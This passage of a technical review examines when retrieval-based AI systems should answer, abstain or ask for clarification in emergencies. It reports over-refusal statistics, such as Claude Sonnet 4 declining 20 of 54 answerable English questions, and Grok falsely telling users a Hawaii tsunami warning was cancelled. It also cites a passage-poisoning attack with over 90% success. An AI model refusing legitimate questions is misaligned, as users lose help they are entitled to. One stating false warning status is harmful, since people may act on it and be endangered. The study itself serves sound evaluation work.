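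Two pairs of models are a narrow basis for a general claim, and the program that classified the responses agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. Still, a plausible cause is that standard training for reasoning rewards only correct answers, so a guess can never score worse than "I don't know". Arora and colleagues quote a model trained this way that ran short of time on a geometry problem and wrote, "I'll guess 1". *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also links abstention to what the training rewards.

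The most detailed recent test of RAG uses the game Minecraft, whose documentation changes as developers add features. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) gave 27 models a copy of the game's wiki from 31 March 2025 and asked them 700 questions that the copy could answer and 300 about features documented later. The test resembles an emergency in one useful respect, because the documents were written before conditions changed.

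Thakur and colleagues tested 40 configurations of models, some of which can run with or without extended reasoning. In 38 configurations, one round of search made the model significantly more likely to abstain on unanswerable questions. Joren and colleagues found that retrieval reduced abstention across all questions, including those that the passages made answerable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, declined 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The difference in which questions were counted may partly explain the apparent conflict, but it does not explain Gemma's jump in wrong answers, so the effect of retrieval probably also depends on the model and the material.

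Letting models request up to two more rounds of searching undid part of the gain. Correct abstention fell significantly in 30 of the 40 configurations, while answer accuracy rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Rewording the query and reranking the results lowered correct abstention in all 12 models tested. These are standard improvements, and the humanitarian reporting system described earlier also rewords its questions. An agency that adds them should therefore measure both refusals and accuracy again. Larger models answered more accurately, but correct abstention was not significantly associated with model size or release date.

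*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, ChatGPT Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. It measured how much more often each model declined to answer when the correct option was replaced with a wrong one. The average increase was only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for two models, ChatGPT Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8). When the correct option was present, refusal rates ranged from 0% to 63%, with ChatGPT Astra the highest. A high refusal rate can therefore reflect general caution more than an ability to notice that the answer is missing. Some refusals may have been reasonable even when the correct option was present, because a model can be unsure of an answer that is on the list.

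### Training a model to abstain

Adding "I don't know" to the training data is not enough to make a model abstain more often. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on 2,000 questions, with the answers to 400 of them replaced by "I don't know". On the Musique dataset, the model abstained on 11.8% of questions before training and about 2% after, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The results were similar whether they chose the 400 at random or from questions whose passages lacked the information needed to answer them.

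Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a more elaborate method called *GRACE*, unrelated to the GraphRAG test of the same name. They ran several search methods on each question. For half of the training examples, they made sure the results included the supporting passage. For the other half, they replaced it with a distracting passage. Both halves contained realistic search results, so the model could not succeed by spotting off-topic text.

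The model then received 0.5 for following the output format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence was sufficient. A wrong judgement ended the scoring at 0.5. If the model correctly chose to answer from the evidence, it received a further reward, R_c, for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer.

These numbers imply how sure the model should be before it answers. Let p be the probability that the evidence is sufficient. Answering earns 0.5 + p(1 + R_c) on average, and declaring the evidence insufficient earns 0.5 + (1 − p). Answering therefore pays when

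p > 1 / (2 + R_c).

If R_c is 0.5, the limit is 40%, so the reward favours answering even when the evidence is more likely than not to be insufficient. A version for emergencies could raise the limit by giving a larger reward for correctly reporting that the evidence is insufficient.

Training raised the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B handled correctly from 42.2% to 74.9% on QASPER, a set of questions about research papers. Its correct answers to answerable questions fell from 78.8% to 74.3%. On HotpotQA, which uses Wikipedia, both percentages rose. But when Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, its correct refusals fell from 89.2% to 44.6%, while its correct answers rose from 27.4% to 88.9%. Llama had declined far too many questions before the training and declined too few after it. The experiments used only small models and one run of each, so chance may account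 for some of the variation.

Models trained with the comparison methods can decline far too many questions or far too few. On QASPER, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with TrustAlign correctly declined 97.6% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 9.7% of the answerable ones. A model of the same size trained with ARENA correctly answered 69.2% of the answerable questions but declined only 0.4% of the unanswerable ones.

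In *GRACE*, when the evidence is insufficient, the model may give its best guess from memory with a disclaimer, and the training does not score the guess. This would need to change for emergency use, because a frightened resident may read a guessed evacuation route and skip the disclaimer.

### Over-abstention

TrustAlign's model would get nearly full marks on a test made only of unanswerable questions. In *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) measured both errors: answering when the documents don't contain the answer, and abstaining when they do. They wrote 54 answerable questions in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, so that no model could answer from memory. They then made 60 more that called for abstention, mostly by removing the supporting passages. They also translated the whole set into English.

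| Model | Correct when abstention was right (Japanese / English) | Declined an answerable question (Japanese / English) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0% / 96.7% | 14.8% / 37.0% |
| GPT-5 | 90.0% / 93.3% | 3.7% / 9.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3% / 86.7% | 3.7% / 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% / 83.3% | 20.4% / 22.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4 did best on questions that called for abstention, but it also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions in English and 8 in Japanese. The questions were the same apart from the translation, so an agency that serves people in two languages has to test both. Llama 3.1 8B often invented answers and often declined answerable questions, so adjusting its abstention threshold alone would reduce one error but increase the other. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, and with only 54 answerable questions, each one changes the over-abstention rate by almost 2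 percentage points.

Poor document preparation causes some of these refusals. When Itai and colleagues split large tables across several passages and shuffled them, nearly all models failed to extract the data, and many declined to answer although the evidence was complete. The same could easily happen with a table of shelters and opening hours. Strict instructions can also cause refusals. Using the prompt from RefusalBench, another abstention test, Thakur and colleagues instructed models to answer only from the supplied text, and the models declined many answerable questions. Some of those refusals were probably correct under that rule, because the search had missed the target passage for 9% of the answerable questions.

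### From "not found" to "no"

A system can also give a negative answer when the information is missing. Leung and colleagues asked a system how much a company had raised through large-scale financing in December 2018. The documents covered 2018 but did not mention fundraising, and the system answered that the company "did not raise any funds". In the Minecraft test, Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give no protection. The item existed, but the wiki copy was too old to include it. Thakur and colleagues call this premise denial and do not count it as abstention. Without retrieval, extended reasoning made 8 of 13 models significantly less likely to abstain, and premise denials replaced most of the lost abstentions.

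Suppose someone asks during an emergency, "Is there an evacuation order for Zone C?" If the system finds no order, it is justified in answering "No" only if any existing order would be in the collection and the search would have found it. Database designers call the first condition the closed-world assumption. It suits an airline's list of booked seats, where an unlisted seat is free, but not a folder of emergency bulletins, which can arrive late or not at all.

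The size of the error depends on how complete the collection is. Let p be the probability that an order exists before the search, and h the probability that the system would find it if it did. Assuming that the system never reports an order that does not exist, the probability that there is an order after an empty search is

p(1 − h) / [p(1 − h) + (1 − p)].

Suppose the probability p that an order exists is 20%, the collection holds 90% of current orders, and the search finds 91% of the orders in the collection, as it did for the answerable Minecraft questions. The probability h that the system finds an existing order is then about 0.82, and a system that answers "No" whenever it finds no order would be wrong in about 4% of those answers. If the fire is spreading, so that p is 50%, and a network failure leaves the device with only half of the current orders, h drops to about 0.46 and about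 35% of the "No" answers would be wrong.

A negative answer is safe when a document states it. If an official register lists every zone and the entry for Zone C reads "no order at 14:10", the system can quote that entry with its time. If the register lists only the zones under an order, Zone C's absence is evidence that it has no order only if the agency guarantees that the list is complete for that area and time. The device must also hold the current version, and it should look up the zone by its exact name, because a similarity search can miss an entry. Without such a register, the system should report its search result: "No evacuation order for Zone C was found in the bulletins received up to 14:10. There may be an order that this device has not received." It should then give the emergency line's number.

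## Documents that are wrong, outdated or contradictory

Suppose an agency opens a school as a shelter at noon and closes it at three, but the system holds only the noon bulletin. If a resident asks at four whether the school is open, none of the checks for missing information will stop the system from answering "yes". The bulletin has a high search score and contains a phrase that answers the question. It also counts as sufficient context, because context can be sufficient even when it is false or outdated.

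A system usually cannot detect the error from the wording of a misleading passage, so it needs something to compare the passage with, such as a later bulletin, a second source or what the model learned in training. A contradiction between two documents is a sign that something is wrong, but the system must then choose between them or show both.

### The same questions with good and bad passages

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how differently models treat missing and misleading evidence. The test, called GRAB-RAG, uses 500 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and 500 from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from two Wikipedia articles. Each question comes with five passages, which can be in four states:

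- **Supportive:** all five contain the answer, with repeats where the dataset has fewer than five such passages.
- **Degraded:** three contain the answer, and two are passages that the search ranked highly but that lack it.
- **Missing:** none contains the answer, although all five ranked highly.
- **Misleading:** one supports a wrong answer, and the other four contain no answer.

A model should answer when the passages are supportive or degraded, and abstain when they lack the answer or are misleading. A program made the misleading passages by replacing the answer in a real passage with another name, year or number. For the question of who sang "I'm gonna run away from you", it changed the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer and left the rest of her biography unchanged. The program could make a clean replacement for 202 of the Natural Questions items and 330 of the HotpotQA items, and the results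 for misleading passages cover only these.

Setiawan tested Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B under five policies. The simplest was a prompt to answer only from the passages, with no advice on abstaining. A second prompt instructed the model to abstain if the passages lacked enough information, and a third instructed it to reason step by step about whether they had enough before deciding.

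Under the other two policies, the conflict check and the passage check, the system also asked the model to answer from memory, without any passages. If the model had no answer, or rated its confidence below 50 out of 100, the system kept the answer based on the passages. Otherwise, the conflict check compared the two answers, and the system abstained if their wording differed too much (an F1 below 0.8). The passage check used a separate model to judge whether any passage contradicted the answer from memory, and the system abstained if one did.

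| Policy | Answered with misleading passages | Correct answers lost with supportive passages | Answered with supportive passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice on abstaining | 58.2% | 0.2% | 91.7% |
| Explicit instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 0% by definition | 79.3% |
| Reasoning first | 37.8% | 5.3% | 78.5% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 49.8% | 33.4% |
| Passage check | 14.0% | 31.0% | 54.7% |

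The figures are averages over the three models and two datasets. The column of lost answers counts only questions that the model answered correctly under the explicit instruction, so that policy scores zero. Compared with the simplest prompt, however, the explicit instruction turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct.

When the evidence was missing, the explicit instruction almost always stopped the models from answering. No model answered more than 1% of the questions in the paired comparison on either dataset, although Setiawan's summary gives a looser limit of 3%. When the passages were misleading, models given the same instruction answered 41.6% of the questions on average, ranging from 13.6% for Phi on HotpotQA to 74.3% for Llama on Natural Questions. Of these answers, 63% repeated the planted error and 3% were correct. The models had arguably followed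 the instruction, since the passages contained enough information to answer the questions.

### Why memory is a poor check in an emergency

The conflict check reduced wrong answers by about two-thirds, but it also discarded half of the model's correct answers. The check depends on what the model remembers. Phi had no answer from memory for 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and there the check only lowered the share of misleading questions answered from 13.6% to 13.0%. Models would also have no answer from memory for many emergency questions, because these concern today's events.

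The check could do more harm when the model has a memorised answer, because its memory is also out of date. Suppose a county used the school as its shelter in every past flood but has moved the shelter to a sports hall this year. The system would accept an old emergency plan because it matches the model's memory, and reject the new bulletin because it doesn't. Setiawan found a similar failure with the passage check, which let a planted error through when the model had memorised the same wrong answer.

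A better reference would prevent much of the loss of correct answers. In a diagnostic run with Llama on Natural Questions, Setiawan replaced the remembered answer with the correct one. The share of correct answers lost with supportive passages fell from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the share of misleading questions answered stayed at about 7%. In live use, an agency could supply something close to the correct answer, such as a current register of shelters maintained separately from the bulletins. The check would still need improvement. With degraded passages, it discarded 58.3% of the correct answers even in the diagnostic run, perhaps because it treated some irrelevant passages as contradictions.

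These results come from testing small models, stored at reduced precision to fit on a home computer, on general-knowledge questions in English. Each set of misleading passages had only one altered passage and none that contradicted it. Setiawan checked 200 of the altered passages by hand and judged 13% of them incoherent. In one, a brewery had replaced the Dutch Empire as Indonesia's opponent. Restricting the analysis to the coherent passages in this sample raised the average answer rate across all policies from 33.0% to 34.1%, so the incoherent passages do not explain the result.

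GRAB-RAG did not test the strongest models of 2026, which may do better. Setiawan cites a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues found that leading models of the time readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent. In GRAB-RAG, models given the explicit instruction answered an average of 63% of misleading questions from Natural Questions, but only 20% of those from HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that a changed name often breaks the link between the two facts in a HotpotQA question, which makes the error easier to notice. A question such as "Is the shelter open?" depends on a single fact, so in this respect it is closer to those in Natural Questions.

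### When a true statement expires

In an emergency, misleading passages are often simply outdated. Some of GRAB-RAG's alterations resemble outdated information. For a question about the last eruption of Mount Etna, for example, the program changed 2017 to 1997, a date that an old web page might give.

Real outdated passages may be harder to detect than the altered ones. For a question about the current president of India, the program replaced Ram Nath Kovind with Jaime Jarrín, a baseball broadcaster. An old page would have named a previous president, a much more plausible error. Kovind left office in 2022, so the "supportive" passage is now outdated too, but the test still marks his name as correct. Any test of current facts needs dates on both its reference answers and its documents.

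The search step cannot distinguish an outdated bulletin from its replacement, and there may be more copies of the outdated one because news sites and residents have had longer to repeat it. A system that retrieves five passages could then get four copies of the outdated bulletin and one of its replacement.

Multiple copies of an outdated bulletin would probably be harder for a model to handle than GRAB-RAG's single altered passage. Setiawan cites an experiment in which Zou and colleagues (2025) planted five false passages for each question, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on the same two datasets. In a collection of bulletins, copies of an old one can fill the search results without an attack. Removing near-identical passages would help, provided that the system does not also remove the correction as a duplicate.

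### The tsunami warning of July 2025

A false change of status could be serious in a real emergency. The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social media site X, gave users false information after a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast. Authorities issued a tsunami warning for Hawaii at 2:43 pm. Grok told users that the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 pm and that Hawaii was safe. The warning remained in force until after 10:30 pm, and the waves did not arrive until later in the evening.

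Four minutes after that false answer, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that warnings were active for Hawaii and parts of Alaska. Users also reported errors about safety warnings in Google's AI search summaries. The danger passed without major damage, and the article does not report any injuries caused by a false answer.

Neither company explained the errors. X did not respond to questions, and Google said that Search updates quickly as new web content appears. Grok may have retrieved an old or false page, misread a correct one or invented the cancellation. Each cause would need a different remedy, and filtering by date would help only if the page was old. The correct reply four minutes later suggests that accurate information was available at about the same time, but it doesn't show what Grok retrieved before giving the false reply.

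The false answer also had details that people look for in a reliable answer: the name of the office responsible for the warning and an exact time, 40 minutes after the warning was issued. A system that ranked claims by the source and time mentioned in them would have chosen the false cancellation over the true warning. Systems should instead take the source and time from the record of how a document arrived, such as through the agency's own feed.

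Cancellations need a stricter rule than warnings. A system could treat a tsunami warning as active until it expires or the issuing office cancels it through its own channel. If a network failure delays the cancellation, some people will stay on high ground longer than necessary. That can be dangerous for a hospital patient, but for most people it is much safer than returning to the beach too early.

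### A Japanese system that showed both sides

When sources disagree, a system can use one to check another. Liu and colleagues (2025), cited by Setiawan, found conflicting information in about 25% of the sets of passages retrieved from the web. Wang and colleagues (2025), also described by Setiawan, used a debate among several AI agents to resolve conflicts between passages. This approach needs at least one retrieved passage that contradicts the wrong one, and GRAB-RAG deliberately left such passages out.

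DISAANA, which Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) developed to search disaster posts, dealt with contradictions in a simpler way. It turned a question such as "What is in short supply in Kumamoto?" into a pattern with a gap, "X is in short supply in Kumamoto". It then searched tweets for that pattern and paraphrases such as "there is not enough X", and returned whatever filled the gap.

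Ohtake, Goto and colleagues (2013), in *NICT Disaster Information Analysis System*, tested a prototype designed to find as many answers as possible, including unexpected ones. On 300 questions about disasters, it returned an average of 1,900 answers per question and found 76% of the known correct answers. Only 56% of the answers it returned were correct, so users needed some way to judge them.

DISAANA ran a second search for posts that contradicted each answer. Mizuno, Tanaka and colleagues (2016), in *WISDOM X, DISAANA and D-SUMM*, give the example of someone asking what happened at a petrochemical complex. If one tweet reported acid rain and another called this a false rumour, the system showed both side by side without deciding which was true. Kiyonori Ohtake (大竹, 2017), in *AIを用いたSNS上の災害関連情報を要約・分析するシステムの利活用*, reports that the system used 2.5 million contradiction patterns, collected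 with the help of AI.

DISAANA also paired reports of a problem with reports of a response, such as "there is not enough milk" and "the milk has arrived". This is useful because opposite statements can both be true at different times. The system drew on up to four days of tweets (Ohtake, 2015, *DISAster-information ANAlyzer (DISAANA) for SNS*), and supplies can run out and arrive several times in that period.

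After the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake, Japan's Cabinet Secretariat set up a team to analyse Twitter with DISAANA. The team looked for the needs of the many people sleeping in cars or elsewhere outside the official shelters, and passed its findings to the local disaster headquarters. The system found a need for halal food, which Mizuno and colleagues give as an example of an unpredictable answer. According to NICT, Twitter supplied all its posts for about a month instead of the usual 10% sample. 大竹 reports that the official in charge said the system was especially useful just after the earthquake, when local governments were in disarray. This is direct evidence that officials found the answers useful, but it comes from the developers and does not include an error rate.

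### What happened when denials were wrong

D-SUMM, an NICT system that summarised disaster posts by area, used the same analysis module as DISAANA and put a caution mark on any report that another post contradicted. After the Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 2024, NICT checked the rescue requests that D-SUMM had marked in the first 24 hours. Kentaro Torisawa of NICT presented the figures in Japanese in *NICTにおける取り組み、検討のご紹介* (鳥澤, 2024).

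| Municipality | Posts reporting a need for rescue | Contradicting posts | Posts marked as possibly false | Marked posts judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suzu | 268 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Wajima | 306 | 5 | 150 | 0 |
| Nanao | 101 | 1 | 96 | 96 |

NICT judged 104 of the 254 marked posts (41%) to be false, but the share varied widely between towns. In Nanao, a single contradicting post cast doubt on 96 rescue posts, and NICT judged all 96 to be false. In Wajima, five contradicting posts cast doubt on 150 rescue posts, and NICT judged none of the 150 to be false.

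D-SUMM only marked contradicted posts, so staff could still see all of them. Hiding them would have removed 150 posts in Wajima, many of which may have been genuine calls for help. If the system had accepted the majority claim, it would have treated the 96 false posts in Nanao as true. NICT also found posts that wrongly called true reports false, which it had not seen in D-SUMM's earlier years of operation. Such posts may explain the Wajima figures.

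NICT staff made these judgements afterwards and from a distance, by checking whether addresses existed, comparing posts with news reports and looking for later messages from the original account. A post they did not judge false could therefore still be false. D-SUMM analysed only 10% of Japanese posts, and it could not mark a false report that nobody had contradicted.

False reports were much rarer after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake. The *2024 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan*, from Japan's communications ministry (MIC), states that NICT considered only one of 573 rescue requests false after that earthquake. A rule that trusted every request would have seemed reliable then but would have failed badly in Nanao in 2024.

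The public trial of D-SUMM ended in March 2024. NICT had transferred the technology of both D-SUMM and DISAANA to private industry, but its accounts do not include a closing date for DISAANA. NICT and its partners have since developed SOCDA, a chatbot that collects reports through the messaging app LINE. By December 2023, 120 local governments were using a commercial service based on SOCDA. An agency can limit SOCDA to people it trusts, such as members of the volunteer fire corps. This should reduce false reports, although trusted people can still be mistaken or send reports that soon go out of date.

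### Choosing between the newest and the most official source

Suppose a resident asks at 17:00, "Is the school shelter open?" The system has a county bulletin from 14:10 that lists the school as open and a resident's post from 16:20 that reads "School is full, they are sending people away". The system could prefer the newer source, prefer the more authoritative one or show both.

| Policy | Answer | If the post is true | If the post is false |
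|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer the newest | "No, the school is full." | The family looks for another shelter | The family avoids a shelter that has room |
| Prefer the most authoritative | "Yes, the school is open." | The family travels to a full shelter | The family finds a place |
| Show both | Both statements, with their sources and times | The family can phone first or go elsewhere | The family may lose time checking |

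Preferring the newest source works well when both documents come from the same office and cover the same subject. A county shelter bulletin issued at 16:30 should replace the county's 14:10 shelter bulletin, but a 16:40 county bulletin about drinking water should not replace either. The rule also fails when a website republishes the 14:10 bulletin at 16:50, because the copy appears to be the latest. The system therefore needs the time the original office issued each statement and, ideally, how long the statement was meant to apply. Between different sources, the rule selects the latest post, so a rumour can easily displace accurate information.

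Preferring the most authoritative source protects against many rumours, but officials can learn of an event after the public does. During floods in the Japanese prefecture of Oita in July 2017, a Twitter post was the first report that the water had carried away a railway bridge. The railway company was unaware of the loss when the news reached it, according to 鳥澤. The company would normally be the best authority on its own bridge, so a system that preferred the most authoritative source would have rejected a true and urgent report.

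A source's authority also depends on the subject. The county may be the best source on its shelters but not on a tsunami warning, and two agencies responsible for the same road may disagree. A digital signature shows who issued a document, but the information in it may no longer be true.

The age of the official statement should affect how much weight a contradicting post receives. Suppose the bulletin was correct when the county issued it, and half of all such statements about shelters stop being true within six hours. The probability that a bulletin is out of date after t hours is then

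c = 1 − 2^(−t/6).

Suppose also that a post like the resident's is five times as likely to appear if the shelter is full as if it still has room. After the system finds the post, the probability that the bulletin is out of date becomes

5c / (5c + 1 − c).

For a 20-minute-old bulletin, this probability is about 16%, so the official statement is probably right. For the 14:10 bulletin at 17:00, it is about 66%, so the post is more likely to be right. A system that always trusted the same source would choose the less likely answer in one of these cases. The numbers are invented, but an agency could estimate real ones from past records of how long shelters, road closures and warnings stayed unchanged.

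If the system shows both statements, it does not have to choose between them, but the user then has to resolve the conflict, perhaps with little time. Showing both also becomes impractical when there are many contradictions. Mizuno and colleagues write that DISAANA often gave too many answers to grasp quickly, which is why they built D-SUMM to summarise them. Showing both can also create unnecessary doubt. If the county announced in a later bulletin that the school had closed, the system should not present the earlier bulletin as equally valid.

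None of the experiments described here compared these policies on emergency documents, so the choice rests mainly on reasoning and a few cases. A sensible combination would be to replace an older statement with a newer one from the same office on the same subject, and to show both statements when different sources disagree. A warning would stay active until it expired or the issuing office cancelled it. In the example, the system would answer: "The county listed the school as open at 14:10. A resident reported at 16:20 that it was full. The county has not confirmed this, so call the shelter line before you travel." The answer should also include the shelter line's number, and the nearest other shelter if the county lists one.

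## Questions with more than one meaning

A system with current, consistent bulletins can still give bad advice if it misinterprets the question. A question is ambiguous if it has several readings with different answers, as "Is the bridge open?" does in a town with two bridges. It is underspecified if it leaves out a fact that the answer depends on, such as the place, the time or the person. "Should we leave?" has one reading, but the answer depends on where the user is, just as the dose in AbstentionBench depended on the dog's weight. Noisy input is a question garbled by typing, speech recognition or translation, as when a caller asks about Mill Road and the system receives "Milford".

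Each problem needs a different response. If there are two bridges, the system can give the status of both. If the question doesn't name a place, the system can use the phone's location or ask. If a name is garbled, the system needs to confirm it ("Did you say Mill Road?"), because a list of the possible meanings of "Milford" would not include the road the caller meant. Many researchers also call underspecification "ambiguity", so some of the figures below cover both.

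### Noisy input

*NoiseQA* (2021), an early study of interface errors, points out that they are nearly everywhere because users always reach a question-answering system through some interface. Light typing errors may do little harm. *RAFT* (2026), which describes a search system for technical support, swapped neighbouring letters in 2% of the longer words, and the rate of finding the right past case changed by at most 0.33 percentage points. Adding one message about an unrelated problem lowered the rate for ordinary RAG by 26 to 49 points, and people in an emergency may well raise two problems in one conversation.

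Speech recognition errors are more serious because they often affect names. *On the Impact of Speech Recognition Errors in Passage Retrieval* (2022) converted written questions to speech and back to text. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words, was 21% on one dataset and 34% on another. Common errors included phonetic spellings of rare names. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) tested four synthetic English accents. On one benchmark, a name was corrupted in 87–96% of the cases where answers got worse. More elaborate search methods increased the loss in answer quality, and most of it remained after two simple corrections.

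Emergency questions depend heavily on the names of roads, shelters and zones. A system that takes spoken questions should therefore check each name against a list of local places and repeat the name in its answer. Both speech experiments used computer-generated voices, so neither tested frightened callers or background sirens.

### Ambiguity in ordinary searches

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) sets the task of finding every plausible answer to a question and rewriting the question to fit each one. For example, a system asked when the first Harry Potter film came out should give both 4 November 2001, when it premiered in London, and 16 November, when it opened in cinemas. Crowdworkers searched Wikipedia for the answers to 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. More than half of the questions in the development and test sets had several answers. In a sample of 100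 items, unclear references to events were the most common cause of ambiguity (39%), and 13% depended on when the question was asked.

The workers often found the second meaning only after reading several pages. A system may also have to search before it can tell that a question is ambiguous, since the wording of "Is the bridge open?" does not show that the bulletins mention two bridges. Min and colleagues preferred a full set of answers because it does not prolong the search. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) instead supplied a clarifying question for each of 5,653 ambiguous questions.

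Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*, separated doubt about what a question means from doubt about the answer. If q is the question, d one of its readings and a an answer, then

P(a | q) = Σ_d P(a | d) P(d | q).

Suppose 60% of the people who ask whether "the bridge" is open mean Mill Road bridge, and the rest mean another bridge. If the system is 95% sure that Mill Road bridge is closed and 95% sure that the other is open, answering "no" is right for only about 59% of the people who ask. Better information about the bridges would raise this to 60% at most.

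Cole and colleagues tested Google's PaLM without documents. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured confidence by how many matched the model's main answer. When 80% of the given answers had to be correct, the model could answer 26.2% of the AmbigQA questions using this score and 17.4% using its own probabilities. However, an answer counted as correct if it fitted any reading of the question, so "open" would pass if one bridge was open, even if the user meant another that was closed. When the answer had to fit the reading the model had stated, the 26.2% fell to 20.6%. None of the methods reliably identified ambiguous questions. The best was right 58% of the time, while always guessing "ambiguous" would have been right 53% of the time.

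Ambiguous questions are hard to detect partly because clear questions can also have several different answers. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, call a question ambiguous only if its valid answers cannot all be true under a single interpretation. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous because Tbilisi and Atlanta conflict, while "Where is the Colosseum?" is clear because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct. Their detector generates up to ten answers, estimates whether each pair conflicts, and classifies the question from the pattern of conflicts. Using Qwen2.5-14B on factual questions, it scored 61 for ambiguous questions and 86 for clear ones on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. The earlier method that best detected ambiguous questions scored 51 and 64.

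The definition suits emergency questions, but Lee and colleagues left out of the test any question whose answer changes over time or depends on the user. Most questions residents ask in a flood are of this kind.

### What "Should we leave?" leaves out

Suppose a user asks "Should we leave?" at 14:20, and the newest document is the 14:10 flood bulletin, which contains an instruction for Zone B to leave by Station Road. The question leaves out at least four facts.

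| Missing fact | Effect on the advice | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user is | Zone B has an instruction to leave, and other zones have none | Use the phone's location or ask |
| When they would leave | None, because the bulletin sets no deadline | Assume they mean now |
| Who "we" are | None, because the bulletin addresses all residents of the zone | Answer without asking |
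| Whether they have a car | None in the bulletin, but some people may need help to leave | Give the emergency number |

The system should ask only for the user's location, because no other fact changes the advice. If the user doesn't know their zone, the system should ask for a street name and look up the zone. Other facts could matter with a different bulletin. If the county had sent buses for people without cars, for example, the system would also need to ask about transport. A fixed list of questions would miss this, so the system has to work out what to ask from the documents it has found.

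Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, turned a similar idea into a training reward. They found that models with instructions alone either asked for clarification every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Their method scores a clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer:

log P(answer | question, reply) − log P(answer | question).

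If learning the zone raises that probability from 50% to 95%, the score is 0.64 (using natural logarithms). The question "How many of you are there?" would score about zero. A separate reward trains the model to decide when to ask.

### Asking too rarely or too often

Models can often recognise that a question is ambiguous, but they usually answer it anyway. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave 1,000 AmbigQA questions to ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models identified 60–80% of the ambiguous ones, although they also flagged many clear ones. When asked simply to answer, they typically did so more than 95% of the time. Even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when they were given retrieved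 passages, which is a concern for RAG.

A newer model made the opposite error. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) tested whether models could tell when a conversation needed a clarifying question. Some clear questions only looked ambiguous, such as one about "this division" from a user who had already mentioned working in the Northeast division.

| Model | Ambiguous questions recognised | Clear questions recognised | Clear questions that looked ambiguous, recognised |
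|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, with instructions only | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| Granite 4.1 3B, after training | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol would have responded with an unnecessary clarifying question in more than half of the cases that only looked ambiguous. In a flood, an example would be replying "Which zone are you in?" to a user who has just written "I'm in Zone B". When it had retrieved documents, its clarifying questions also included only 64% of the options they should have, so a resident might not find their zone among the choices.

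The small trained model did much better, making no errors on the 196 test questions that came with documents. That perfect score may partly reflect how He and colleagues built the test. They added newly written ambiguous questions to existing conversations, while the clear questions came from the original conversations, so the model could have learned to notice questions that didn't fit. However, a similar model kept its lead on banking and telecoms questions that were not in the training data.

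Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, showed 50 non-experts videos filmed inside homes and collected 500 questions the participants would ask a robot. Reviewers judged that the robot should decline 32.4% of them because the question was unclear or the video lacked the answer. Older participants and those with less formal education tended to ask vaguer questions. An agency that tests a system only on its own staff may therefore see too few unclear questions.

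For the AbstainEQA benchmark, annotators wrote another 1,636 questions that should not be answered and paired them with the same number of answerable ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, abstained on 42.8% of the questions that should not be answered, compared with 91.2% for people. The gap was widest for unclear references, such as "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. People abstained on 88.6% of these questions, while the six models abstained on 0% to 10.6%.

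Telling Qwen2.5-VL 7B that it might need to abstain made it abstain more often but less accurately. It abstained on 75.9% of the questions that called for it, up from 28.6%, but only 56.8% of its abstentions were correct, down from 76.9%. A model that declined every question would have scored 50% on that second measure. The test used 2025 models and questions about household videos, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would handle bulletins.

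### Training a model to answer, ask or abstain

In *PassiveQA*, Baidya (2026) trained a model to answer if no necessary fact is missing, ask for a missing fact if the user could supply it, and abstain if the user could not. For example, someone who asks "Am I entitled to redundancy pay?" can say how long they have worked for their employer, but someone who asks whether the tap water is safe cannot supply a test result that the documents lack.

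Baidya first tested three RAG systems without special training on 900 questions, divided equally among the three actions. They chose the right action 34%, 34% and 38% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Baidya then trained Mistral 7B on 9,000 examples drawn from government rules, conversations about Wikipedia articles, questions that combine several facts, and confidentiality agreements. The trained model's average F1 over the three actions was 55.6%, compared with 35.3% for the best untrained system. It scored 71.2% for answering, 63.4% for abstaining and only 32.6% for asking.

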